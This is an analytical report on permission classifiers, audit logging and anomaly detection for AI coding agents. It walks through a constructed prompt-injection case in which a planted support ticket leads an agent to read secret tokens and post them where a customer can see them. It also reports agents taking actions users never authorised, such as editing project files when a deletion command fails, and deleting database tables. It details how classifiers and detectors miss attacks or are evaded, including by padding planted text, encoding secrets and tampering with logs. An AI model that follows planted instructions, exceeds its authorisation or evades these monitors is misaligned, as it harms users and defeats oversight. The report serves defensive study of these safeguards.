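Anthropic leaves out the explanations because an agent could use them to mislead the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved something earlier. It leaves out the results because they can contain planted instructions. Suppose a file tells the agent to post the project's secrets to a web address. The agent may do so, but the classifier receives only the user's request and the proposed upload, not the file, and can block the upload because it doesn't fit the request.

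Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of input. Adding the explanations and results made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

A drawback of this design is that the classifier can't trace where a parameter came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's number in a query result, made it up, or took it from a planted instruction. An approval prompt that names the customer's ticket as the likely source of the token query relies on information that Anthropic chose to withhold from the classifier.

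The protection also depends on planted text staying out of the user's messages. In *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, researchers put the instruction for a call into the user's input, and auto mode allowed every call they presented. Users need a way to authorise unusual actions, but when a developer pastes a customer's ticket into the chat, the classifier receives the customer's words as if they were the developer's. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier for Anthropic. Its account, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), lists the meaning of user authorisation among the main problems in building such a check.

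### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic first measured the classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained real calls from its own employees. The second contained overreaching actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third contained data leaks that Anthropic had generated artificially, many of them disguised.

| | False positives, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 overreaching actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
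|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine actions, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since replaced the model behind the classifier and given it more information, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

If one call in 1,000 is harmful, adding the second stage avoids about 8,100 false blocks per 100,000 calls but lets about ten more harmful calls through. That is worthwhile unless missing a harmful call is more than about 780 times as bad as a false block. A false block usually just makes the agent retry, and a stolen production key could easily be worse than 780 retries. For a database that holds such keys, the fast filter alone might be the better choice.

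In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

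Even a low false-positive rate makes blocks common. In August, Anthropic cited the software company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a block, as evidence that auto mode was working. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed calls, all harmless, has about a 10% chance of at least one block. Most of the blocks at Gusto could therefore have been mistakes.

### Apollo's attacks

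By August Anthropic had three new sets of results besides the tester experiment. One came from a two-week pilot in which Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

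Some of that improvement could have come from tuning the classifier to attacks that Anthropic had already seen, so Apollo kept back a separate set to test it. On that set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Starting from a 12% miss rate, those changes would give 7.8%, so the improvement seems to extend to unfamiliar attacks.

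These figures come from Anthropic's article; Apollo's account gives none. Neither source reports the false-positive rate after the changes, so a stricter classifier could explain part of the gain. Anthropic also warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

### No successes in 720 attempts

The most impressive result came from the Trajectory Labs test, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of Anthropic's three latest models.

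This result is probably due mostly to the models themselves. Without any permission checks, the attacks had succeeded only 0.09% of the time, or less than once in 720 attempts on average, so zero successes would have been likely even if auto mode had done nothing. Zero successes also don't prove that the true rate is zero. If all 720 attempts were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario probably turn out much alike. If they always did, the test would amount to 72 attempts, and the true rate could be as high as about 4%.

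The same test gives clearer evidence for Codex's Auto-review, because the model it guarded was easier to fool. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the current rate may differ.

Auto-review also checks fewer actions than auto mode does. In Codex's default sandbox, it reviews only requests to act outside the project folder or otherwise cross the sandbox boundary. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) left auto-review out of its comparison of approval systems partly because most of the harms in its tests would never have triggered a review.

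### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in everyday sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Production-level harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as the deletion of rows from a live database, occurred in 2.4% of the flagged sessions under auto mode and 6.3% of those under manual approval.

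The way sessions were selected makes it hard to attribute the difference to auto mode. Auto mode was still optional, so the people who used it may have had different habits and projects from those who didn't. The flagging could also create a gap by itself. Suppose each mode has 10 harmful sessions, but the safety systems flag 160 sessions under manual approval and 400 under auto mode, perhaps because a blocked action makes a session more likely to be flagged. The harmful share would be 6.3% under manual approval and 2.5% under auto mode, even though auto mode had prevented no harmful sessions. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in either group or the share of all sessions that its systems flagged.

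Using a model for grading adds another problem, because it may share the classifier's typical mistake of seeing consent where the user gave none. It would then record the resulting harm as something the user requested and not count it. This would affect auto mode more, because the harmful actions the classifier lets through are often those that look authorised. On the other hand, auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption, so its sessions may contain more actions and chances for harm. The comparison is encouraging, but it can't show how much harm auto mode prevents.

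### Ambiguous requests

The first independent test gave much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how auto mode handles requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 such requests. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a simulated computing cluster where similar jobs must keep running. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected things the user hadn't authorised.

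| | Unauthorised actions blocked | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 27 of 142 (19.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 actions the classifier checked | 27 of 91 (29.7%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The miss rate was 81.0% overall and 70.3% for the actions that the classifier checked. The classifier also blocked authorised actions slightly more often than unauthorised ones, so on this benchmark it showed no ability to tell them apart. This was partly because the agent retried blocked commands one at a time, which inflated the number of false positives.

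The other 93 actions (36.8%) were file edits, which skip the classifier, and 51 of them were unauthorised. Most occurred when the researchers asked the agent to delete old stored files. If the agent couldn't find the command it expected, it instead edited the project file that listed them. The share of unchecked actions depends heavily on this set-up, because many companies keep such records outside the project folder. But some teams manage their servers and data pipelines through project files, where an edit can do as much damage as a command.

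Ji and colleagues stress that their 81.0% can't be compared with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They tested one model in April 2026 and didn't test prompt injection. A language model judged the individual actions, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 44 of 50 actions.

The weakness they found still matters for planted instructions. To know whether a job belongs to the user, the classifier would need the list of jobs and their owners, which is in a tool result. It tended to catch commands that affected many targets and miss those that affected a single wrong one, so it may also miss the token theft, which takes just one query and one message.

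Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to the study. The company's August article doesn't mention it, and its November documentation still exempts most edits in the project folder.

### Commands that hide what they do

Willison (2026) agreed in August that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but he doubted that it could handle a malicious package. A third-party package might, for example, include instructions to download model files before running its tests, using a second package that steals data. The command looks like ordinary preparation, and the instructions seem to come from software that the developer chose. Willison couldn't see how any version of auto mode would protect against this. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Later that month, he relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's claim that he had found an attack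 that gets past auto mode 80% of the time.

Wu, Chen and colleagues measured a related problem with 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a project tool that also deletes or overwrites a file it shouldn't touch. Harm occurred in 71.6% of the tasks with no approval and in 62.7% with auto mode. On a broader set of 682 tasks, about 40% of them with planted instructions, the rates were 19.7% and 14.8%. The researchers ran Claude Code with its own rules but used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, and they ran the unguarded agent in a different program. The results therefore reflect auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic sells.

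In one task, the user asked the agent to run a database migration with `make migrate`. Auto mode allowed the requested command, but the project's tool also dropped three tables.

Wu, Chen and colleagues propose an alternative, Caper, which runs each shell command in an isolated container. It then gives an approving model a summary of the files the command changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted. If the model refuses, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. In the migration task, the summary showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so Caper blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part that was needed.

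When Caper replaced the built-in classifier in Claude Code, with the same models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Caper blocked 2.0% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless, compared with 3.9% for auto mode. A model that predicted the effects from the command and its files, without running them, kept harm to 3.9% but blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks.

Caper covers only shell commands, and it can't take back anything that has left the container, so it wouldn't help with a query sent through an MCP server to a remote database. The researchers also didn't test it against an attacker who knows how it works, for example one whose program does nothing harmful until the trial run is over.

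### Would auto mode have stopped the token theft?

In the support-ticket attack, the developer's own rules determine whether the query for the token table reaches the classifier. Auto mode suspends some allow rules, and Anthropic's list of these covers shells, interpreters and similar tools but doesn't mention database tools. If the developer once chose "don't ask again" for `execute_sql`, both the query and the message with the stolen keys would probably go through unchecked.

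Without such a rule, both calls should reach the classifier, because it reviews calls to outside services. The documentation doesn't specify whether the exemption for read-only actions covers a database tool that can only read, so a developer who relies on read-only mode can't be sure that anything checks the queries.

The classifier would receive the developer's request for the latest tickets and the query `SELECT * FROM integration_tokens`. The default rules forbid printing a live credential into the session's transcript, and the table's name suggests that the query would do so. If the secrets were in a table called `app_config`, as in the database study by Kaya and colleagues, the classifier would have little reason to object. It also wouldn't receive the returned rows. Administrators can reduce this risk by declaring where sensitive data is stored, because the default rules also block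 access to declared locations.

The classifier has better grounds for refusing the message. It receives the call's full arguments, which would include the keys, whereas a developer might see only "Hello" and an ellipsis. The default rules forbid writing sensitive details to other people or shared systems unless the user has authorised those details for that recipient, which a request to list tickets doesn't do.

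But the message goes into the developer's own database, and the classifier may have no information showing that a customer can read it there. Anthropic lets administrators list the services their organisation trusts, and the default rules allow data to be sent to them. If the database is on that list, the outcome depends on how the classifier weighs the two rules. No published test appears to cover this attack on auto mode.

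The planted instruction to delete cancelled orders would be easier for the classifier to stop, because it would delete existing records when the user had asked only for a summary of support notes. The default rules block the deletion of stored resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name.

A developer who doesn't want to rely on the classifier can add an ask rule for database writes, which brings up a prompt before the classifier runs. This works well if the MCP server has separate tools for reading and writing. If it has only `execute_sql`, a rule for that tool interrupts every query, and the developer soon has to approve a long run of harmless ones.

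## What must a log record for an injected instruction to be recognised later?

If the classifier and the developer both let the token query through, whoever investigates later has to work from logs, and can start with the database's own. In PostgreSQL, the database behind the Supabase demonstration, each log line can begin with the time, process, account, database and connecting application, according to CYBERTEC's *log_line_prefix*. The pgAudit extension adds details of each statement. The sample entry in Google Cloud's *Audit for PostgreSQL using pgAudit* records the user `alice`, the database `finance` and the statement `SELECT * FROM revenue`.

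Operators have to switch much of this on. According to AWS's *Reference for the pgAudit extension*, pgAudit logs nothing by default and captures the values passed with a statement only if the operator enables that setting. Without it, line 6 of the constructed log would omit the stolen keys if the MCP server passed the message containing them as a parameter, which is good practice in database programming.

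For line 5, a good database log would show that `service_role` ran `SELECT * FROM integration_tokens` at 14:02:26. It wouldn't show who asked for the query, what the agent had just read, whether a person approved the query or what that person saw. More detailed database logging wouldn't help, because the database receives only the query. Other programs along the way have the missing facts.

| Fact | Database | MCP server or gateway | Program around the model, such as Cursor |
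|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text the tool returned | Not usually | Yes | Yes |
| User's request | No | Not usually | Yes |
| Approval and displayed text | No | Not usually | Yes |
| Effect on the stored data | Yes | Only as reported by the database | Only as reported by the tool |

A gateway is often the easiest place for a company to collect records from many agents. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that needs only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, because prompts and reasoning are often confidential. A gateway record of the theft would include the customer's ticket, but without the developer's request an investigator couldn't rule out that someone had asked for the tokens.

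### The fields an investigator needs

A log entry should name the person, the agent and the database account separately, because every developer who uses the `service_role` key appears in the database log under the same name. It should also record the agent's version, since an update can change how easily injected instructions mislead the agent.

The log should include the user's request and any later messages that changed it. The program should copy these word for word rather than rely on the agent's summary, because an agent that has accepted a planted instruction may describe the task to fit that instruction.

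**Full arguments.** The ellipsis in line 6 hid the keys. Even a complete argument can be useless if it refers to something the log doesn't contain. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) used recorded agent runs that identified each browser click by the number of a page element. Its filter missed two harmful clicks, partly because the number didn't show which button the agent had pressed.

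The log entry should record whether the returned data is sensitive as well as the number of rows, because a six-row result looks minor from its row count alone. Recording sensitivity requires someone to have labelled the table.

The log must record the text of the ticket the agent read, or a reference to a stored copy, along with who wrote the ticket and when the agent read it. A reference to the live ticket isn't enough, because the attacker might edit it afterwards.

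The log entry should record whether a person, an allow rule or a classifier approved the call, and exactly what the prompt displayed. The time between the prompt and the answer is also useful. An approval after 0.8 seconds is weak evidence that anyone read the query, although a slow answer could mean only that the developer was away from the screen.

The log must record a step number and a shared **task identifier** for every call in a task, so that an investigator can reconstruct the trace. The MCP server could also put the identifier in the connection's application name, which PostgreSQL can print on every log line. The investigator could then match the agent's records with the database's.

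### The theft with these fields filled in

The entries below describe lines 5 and 6 again. As before, the details are invented.

| Field | Line 5 | Line 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Task and step | 7c1e, step 5 | 7c1e, step 6 |
| Person, agent, account | `dana`, Cursor, `service_role` | `dana`, Cursor, `service_role` |
| User's request | "list the latest support tickets" | "list the latest support tickets" |
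| Arguments | `SELECT * FROM integration_tokens` | `INSERT INTO support_messages (ticket_id, body) VALUES (4127, 'Hello, [secret A] … [secret F]')` |
| Result | 6 rows from a table marked secret, containing secrets A to F | 1 row added, readable by the customer |
| Outside text already read | 20 ticket subjects; messages in ticket 4127 (copy stored) | 20 ticket subjects; messages in ticket 4127 (copy stored) |
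| Decision | Approved by `dana` after 0.9 seconds | Approved by `dana` after 0.8 seconds |
| Text on screen | Full query | Cut off after "Hello," |

An investigator can now see that nobody asked for tokens and that the message contained the same secrets the agent had just read. The stored copy of ticket 4127 contains the planted instruction, which was missing from the earlier log. The last row also shows that the keys were not on the developer's screen when they approved the message, which changes how much blame falls on them.

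The labels "secret A" to "secret F" stand for keyed fingerprints. Before writing an entry, the recorder replaces each known secret with a short code computed from the secret and a key that the agent doesn't have. The same secret always produces the same code, so an investigator can follow it from one call to the next without reading it. An attacker can defeat this by telling the agent to write the secrets backwards or encode them. Zhang and colleagues faced the same problem when checking whether their test attacks had leaked a secret, and used decoders for common disguises.

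### AgentTrace and its three surfaces

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) proposes a schema that covers some of these fields. It divides an agent's activity into three "surfaces". The operational surface records which of the agent's functions ran, when, for how long and whether they failed. The cognitive surface records the exchange with the model, including any reasoning or plan the model wrote out. The contextual surface records contact with files, databases and web services. Every record has an event number, a time, a surface label and identifiers that join it to others in a trace.

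For the token theft, the operational record would contain a call to the query function, and the contextual record would contain the query and a row count. The cognitive record might contain the most revealing line, such as "the ticket asks me to include the integration tokens". An investigator should treat such a line as a clue rather than proof, because a misled agent can also write a misleading explanation.

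The schema has no field for approval. The software also stores summaries of arguments and results, so the text in line 6 could be left out, as it was when the ellipsis replaced it. AlSayyad and colleagues report no tests of the software, either of its claimed low overhead or of whether anyone can find an attack with it.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

AgentTrace writes its local files in an append-only format, adding new lines without editing old ones, but it runs inside the agent's own process. An agent with a shell on the same machine could delete the file unless the operating system prevents it. Claude Code's local transcripts may have the same weakness if the agent runs under the developer's account.

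Zhang and colleagues used AgentTrace's surfaces but sent the records to a separate environment, where agents could add events but not read or change earlier ones. This design is better for an audit, although they assumed, without testing, that attackers couldn't tamper with the log.

A log can also make tampering detectable by chaining its records. If *r*ᵢ is the *i*th record and *H* is a function that turns text into a practically unforgeable fingerprint, each entry stores

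*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ).

Changing one record alters its fingerprint and every fingerprint after it. An attacker who can rewrite the whole file could recompute them all, so the operator has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere else.

Neither method ensures that a new record is true, because an agent that writes its own entries can add a false one to a perfectly protected log. The program around the model or a gateway should therefore write the factual fields, and do so before the call runs. AgentTrace records the start of each call but never blocks a call because logging has failed. That is sensible for debugging a shop assistant, but for a query against a table of secrets, it would be safer to refuse to run the call without a record.

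Records also have to be kept long enough for someone to discover the problem. OpenAI took about 54 days to find its agent's activity on the Medicare portal. Claude Code keeps local transcripts for thirty days by default, and under that limit the evidence would have been deleted before it was found.

### What the common standard leaves optional

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and many monitoring products can read its format. Its conventions for AI define a record for each tool call. The April 2026 version of *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only the type of operation in every such record. It recommends including the tool's name and makes the arguments and result opt-in.

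Without the opt-in fields, lines 5 and 6 would both appear as `execute_tool execute_sql`, with different times and call numbers. An investigator would learn less from them than from the database log.

The OpenTelemetry conventions advise against capturing instructions, user messages and model outputs by default, because they can be large and sensitive. For production systems with these concerns, they recommend storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference in the record. That would suit an audit well, partly because the content can be kept even when sampling discards the trace. A company that saves money by keeping a random one in ten traces has a 90% chance of discarding the one with the theft, but the conventions say that the hook for uploading content should run regardless of sampling.

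OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* only partly cover identity. They provide fields for the agent's name, version and conversation, but require programs to fill them in only when the information is available or applicable. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* argues that these fields suit a developer looking for bugs better than an auditor, who needs to know who authorised the agent. It also points out that the conventions have no field for a person's approval or for whether a policy permitted the call, and the list of tool-call fields from April confirms this.

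This could change. OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June, and they were still in development in August with no official release, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a blog post for the vendor TrueFoundry. Companies can add their own approval fields in the meantime, but other companies' tools won't recognise them.

### Does a recorded approval show what happened?

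A log can contain a correct approval next to an action that doesn't match it. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how often a person's decision determined what actually happened. They gave each of three models 100 cases from a simulated shop, such as cancelling an order, and ran every case once with approval and once with refusal. They checked the results in the shop's data rather than relying on the agent's account.

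The models complied with every refusal. They left 7 of the 300 approved tasks unfinished, in some cases because they issued another confirmation request. Agent frameworks, the programs that pause a tool call for approval and resume it afterwards, caused more problems. Deng and colleagues replayed fixed tool calls through several of them.

| Software | What went wrong | How often |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | Saved the approval but never resumed the action | 336 of 672 approved runs |
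| Google ADK | Ran only one of two actions approved together | All 3 tasks, with each model |
| Agno | Made a transfer after its condition had stopped being true | All 4 approved runs, with each model |
| Public n8n workflows | Carried out the action after a refusal | 4 of 59 workflows |

Three of the four faulty n8n workflows never checked the person's answer. The fourth followed its rejection path but still set the status to "Approved", so anyone reading that status later would conclude that the person had said yes.

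These figures don't show how common the faults are in practice, because Deng and colleagues chose risky cases and the CrewAI runs repeated 42 tasks many times. The study also included no injected instructions and had nobody reading logs. It still supports recording four things separately: the decision, the call the model produced, the call the software sent and the effect on the data. An investigator can then look for where they first differ.

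The researchers' diagnostic program correctly classified 120 records with faults and 20 without, but the researchers had written those faults themselves, so real ones may be harder to classify.

### The costs of a complete record

A log with full arguments and results would contain the six stolen keys, the customers' messages and whatever else the agent had read, which would make the log itself a target for theft. Fingerprints can replace known secrets in the log, but a recorder can't reliably detect every password or health complaint in a customer's message. Storing the full text separately, with fewer readers and a shorter retention period, reduces the exposure. But once the text is deleted, an investigator can see that the agent read three messages in ticket 4127 but can't read them.

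A log's size depends mostly on whether it stores the same text repeatedly. The model receives the whole conversation again at each step, and OpenTelemetry's optional field for model input holds that chat history. If each of *n* calls adds *s* kilobytes, saving the full input every time takes about *s* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 kilobytes, while saving each piece once takes *s* × *n*. For 60 calls that each add 10 kilobytes, the full inputs take 18.3 megabytes and the single copies take 0.6. A log that stores each result once and refers back to it is small enough for most teams to keep.

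Provenance, meaning which text led to a call, is harder to record, and more storage doesn't solve the problem. The recorder can list the texts the agent read before a call, but the model combines them all and produces no reliable record of which one led to it. In the constructed log, ticket 4127 precedes every call from line 4 onwards, including the harmless count of open tickets in line 8. After an hour's work, that list could include hundreds of documents.

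The log should therefore label this field "read before", not "caused by". A shared table name or a matching phrase can narrow the list. An investigator could also rerun the task several times with and without the suspected ticket. If the agent asks for tokens only when the ticket is present, the ticket is very likely the cause. But these reruns require the stored text, a safe copy of the database and access to the same version of the model, which the vendor may have retired.

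### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires logs and oversight only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and safety components of certain regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants is probably high-risk, but one that edits code or lists support tickets isn't high-risk merely because it can reach a sensitive database.

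| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records events relevant to risks and to monitoring its operation |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, resist over-reliance on it, override it and stop it |
| 26 | Organisation using the system | Assign competent, trained people with authority to oversee it, monitor its operation and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

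These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Six months would have been long enough to find the Medicare activity. But Article 12 lists specific log contents only for certain biometric identification systems. For other systems, it sets out what the logs must make possible, so it is debatable whether they must include the text of a customer's ticket or the words on an approval prompt.

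## Which checks on a log would make the injected queries stand out?

An investigator with a complete log could recognise the theft in lines 5 and 6, but would first need to know which session to open. At a company whose agents run 100,000 sessions a month, nobody can open them all, so software has to scan the logs and raise alerts. Such a check is useful only if it catches the theft without flagging too many harmless sessions.

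### Repetition is normal for an agent

Agents routinely run many similar queries from one account, which is also an obvious warning sign that someone may be looking for something to steal. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) recorded 44 attempts by OpenAI's o3 model at tasks that needed data from two databases. The average attempt took 12.67 SQL queries, of which about seven explored tables and columns, four tried part of the answer, and 1.26 attempted the whole query. *Supporting Dynamic Agentic Workloads* (2025) describes agents that search for table names resembling a word in their task, which in a log could look like an intruder searching for a way in.

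Agents also fetch information they already have. In *MEMTRACK* (2025), a test of agents working across several office platforms, one agent fetched the same ticket in its 8th and 25th calls. Others listed all tickets, then listed them again with a limit of 100. In *CARE-PO* (2026), a judge rated 61% of a small model's tool calls as removable, and many of these were repeats.

Repeated steps can be a sign that an agent is stuck, but a hijacked agent need not be stuck. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) found repeated steps in 159 of 334 tasks, and the agents failed 135 of those 159. In the constructed log, the theft takes one query and one message, and the closest thing to a repeat is two lines in which the agent reads the messages of two different tickets.

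A stricter definition of a repeat removes some false alerts. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a repeat only if the call, its arguments and its result are the same, so an agent paging through a long list isn't counted as repeating itself. This measures wasted work more accurately, but it still doesn't measure harm.

### Four checks on the same eight lines

The table applies four kinds of check to the constructed log. The thresholds and harmless tasks are illustrations.

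| Check | Where it fires | Harmless task that also triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Volume: over 50 calls or 1,000 rows in a session | Nowhere | A monthly export |
| Sequence: a step this agent has not taken before | Line 5, if the agent has never read the token table | The first request to repair an integration |
| Request: a call the user's request does not explain | Lines 5 and 6, possibly 4 and 8 | Looking up customers' details without being asked |
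| Data flow: outsider's text read, then a secret table, then a write the outsider can see | Line 6 | Finding out why a customer's integration broke and answering the ticket |

The volume check misses the theft because line 5 returns only six rows, fewer than the harmless ticket query. A threshold low enough to catch it would flag nearly every session. Volume checks work better for bulk theft, such as copying the whole customer table.

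In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested a broader version that used ten features, including the number of calls and the length of tool results. On synthetic traces, it caught 79.5% of attacks but flagged 28.4% of harmless traces. It relied heavily on the length of the results, which an attacker can change. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the planted text, a related detector's catch rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3%.

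A sequence check on tool names alone would also miss the theft, because the logged sequence is `list_tables` followed by seven calls to `execute_sql`. The check has to extract the table and the operation from each query. Line 5 then stands out, unless the agent has already read the token table for a legitimate reason.

The request check automates the comparison that would have exposed the theft to an attentive developer. Meta's AlignmentCheck gives a language model the user's request and the agent's calls, without their results, and asks whether the latest call pursues a goal the user didn't set. Abbasi and colleagues ran it on recorded attacks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it caught 88.3% of the hijacked runs and flagged 3.8% of the harmless ones. On the synthetic traces, the same judge flagged 31.3% of the harmless runs, so the false-positive rate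 depends heavily on the tasks. Vague requests are especially hard to check against, because almost any query could be part of "sort out this customer's problem".

The data-flow check doesn't need to interpret the request, but someone must first label the secret table and the places outsiders can read. It would miss the planted instruction to delete cancelled orders, because no data leaves the database. Catching that attack requires another rule, such as an alert when the agent deletes data after reading text from an outsider.

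A stricter data-flow rule raises an alert only if the outgoing message contains a value from the secret table, which the log's fingerprints would reveal. An agent could then diagnose a broken integration and answer the ticket without an alert, as long as it didn't quote a key. This rule would miss encoded keys that the looser one would catch.

Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, propose enforcing data-flow rules inside the database. Their simplest rule against prompt injection marks each row as sanitised or not, and drops any result that depends on an unsanitised row. In the running example, unless something had first sanitised the customers' text, the developer would get neither the tickets nor the count in line 8, although the count is a number and can't carry an instruction. The prototype added almost no delay to most of the queries in a speed test, but that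 test used a different rule, and the researchers didn't measure how many attacks the system stops.

### Ten attacks in 100,000 sessions

Suppose 10 of the company's 100,000 sessions are harmful. A check with a 95% catch rate and a 1% false-positive rate would flag, on average, 9.5 of the harmful sessions and about 1,000 of the harmless ones. Someone opening these alerts in random order would read about a hundred before finding a harmful session.

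With *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

precision = *b* × *c* / [*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*].

When harmful sessions are this rare, the false-positive rate matters far more than the catch rate. Catching every harmful session would add half a real alert, while halving the false-positive rate would remove 500 false ones. For half of the alerts to be real, the check could flag only about one harmless session in 10,500.

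Published tests rarely show this problem. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for agent traces and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None varied that share.

A few of these papers report the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random attacked session a higher score than a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. One of Abbasi and colleagues' own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but it would still raise 12 false alerts for every real one if 2% of sessions were attacks. If 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% of its alerts would be real.

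### Learning an agent's normal routine

TraceAegis, the October 2025 detector by Liu and colleagues, checks content as well as sequence. It learns from normal traces and gives each tool a level based on how early it tends to appear. For an agent that directs patients to clinic departments, the tool that supplies symptom keywords comes first, then the one that recommends departments, then those that fetch each department's checklist.

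The program next splits every trace into short chains with one tool per level, so a patient sent to both orthopaedics and psychiatry produces two chains. A language model summarises when each chain normally occurs, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. A new trace triggers an alert if it contains an unfamiliar chain, or a familiar one under conditions that don't match the summary.

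Liu and colleagues tested this on the clinic agent and on an agent that files purchase requests. They generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis caught 96.3% of the clinic anomalies. The paper doesn't give false-positive rates, but its other scores imply that about 10 of 300 harmless test traces (3.3%) raised an alert. The implied rate depends heavily on the language model, ranging from about 1% to 36% across the five models and two scenarios.

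On the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 traces with unfamiliar sequences, whichever model it used. Of the 150 traces with a familiar sequence but the wrong content, it missed 20 with the two best models and 86 with the weakest. The token theft is closer to this second group because its tool names follow a familiar order and only the queries are wrong.

In a technology company's internal test, TraceAegis also flagged 132 of 140 crafted anomalies in the traces of an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. One attack made the agent write its report before the step that checks the findings. Liu and colleagues don't report how many normal traces TraceAegis flagged in that test.

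All three agents follow a largely fixed workflow, and each needed its own set of normal traces. This approach could suit an agent that produces the same report every night. But a developer's agent might list tickets in the morning and repair an integration in the afternoon, so an unfamiliar sequence of actions would be much weaker evidence of an injected query.

New tools cause a similar problem. Abbasi and colleagues trained a small neural network on sequences of tool calls, then hid all tool names during testing, as if every tool were new. Its false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Training it with some tool names randomly hidden kept the rate at about 5% to 7%, but the network still became worse at ranking attacked traces above harmless ones.

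### What the calls contain

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, examines how much reading arguments and results improves a detector. One version used metadata (the tool's name, the length of its response and a code computed from the arguments). The other converted the text of the arguments and responses into numbers that represent its meaning.

The main data set, RAS-Eval, had 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions. Neural networks of the same type reached an AUROC of 0.640 using metadata and 0.917 using content. A simpler method based on decision trees did best, with an AUROC of 0.975. It caught 92.7% of attacks and flagged 7.1% of harmless sessions. On ATBench, a second data set with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the same method caught only 64.3% of attacks and flagged 27.4% of harmless sessions.

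These results support logging full arguments and responses, but the share of attacks caught depended on how much of the traffic they changed. A detector caught 86.9% of the attacks that altered both arguments and responses, but only 21 of the 57 (36.8%) that altered arguments alone, for example by replacing one file path with another. Similarly, the token query differs from a harmless query by a table name. The planted ticket would give a content detector more evidence if the log includes the ticket's text.

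Zavrak also shows that a test can easily overstate a detector's performance. When the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data, the AUROC of a metadata detector rose from 0.640 to 0.898, because the detector had learned which tools belonged to which task. Keeping each task in only one of the two datasets fixes this. However, all the attacked sessions in RAS-Eval came from one language model and the harmless ones from eight, so a content detector may partly have learned that model's writing style.

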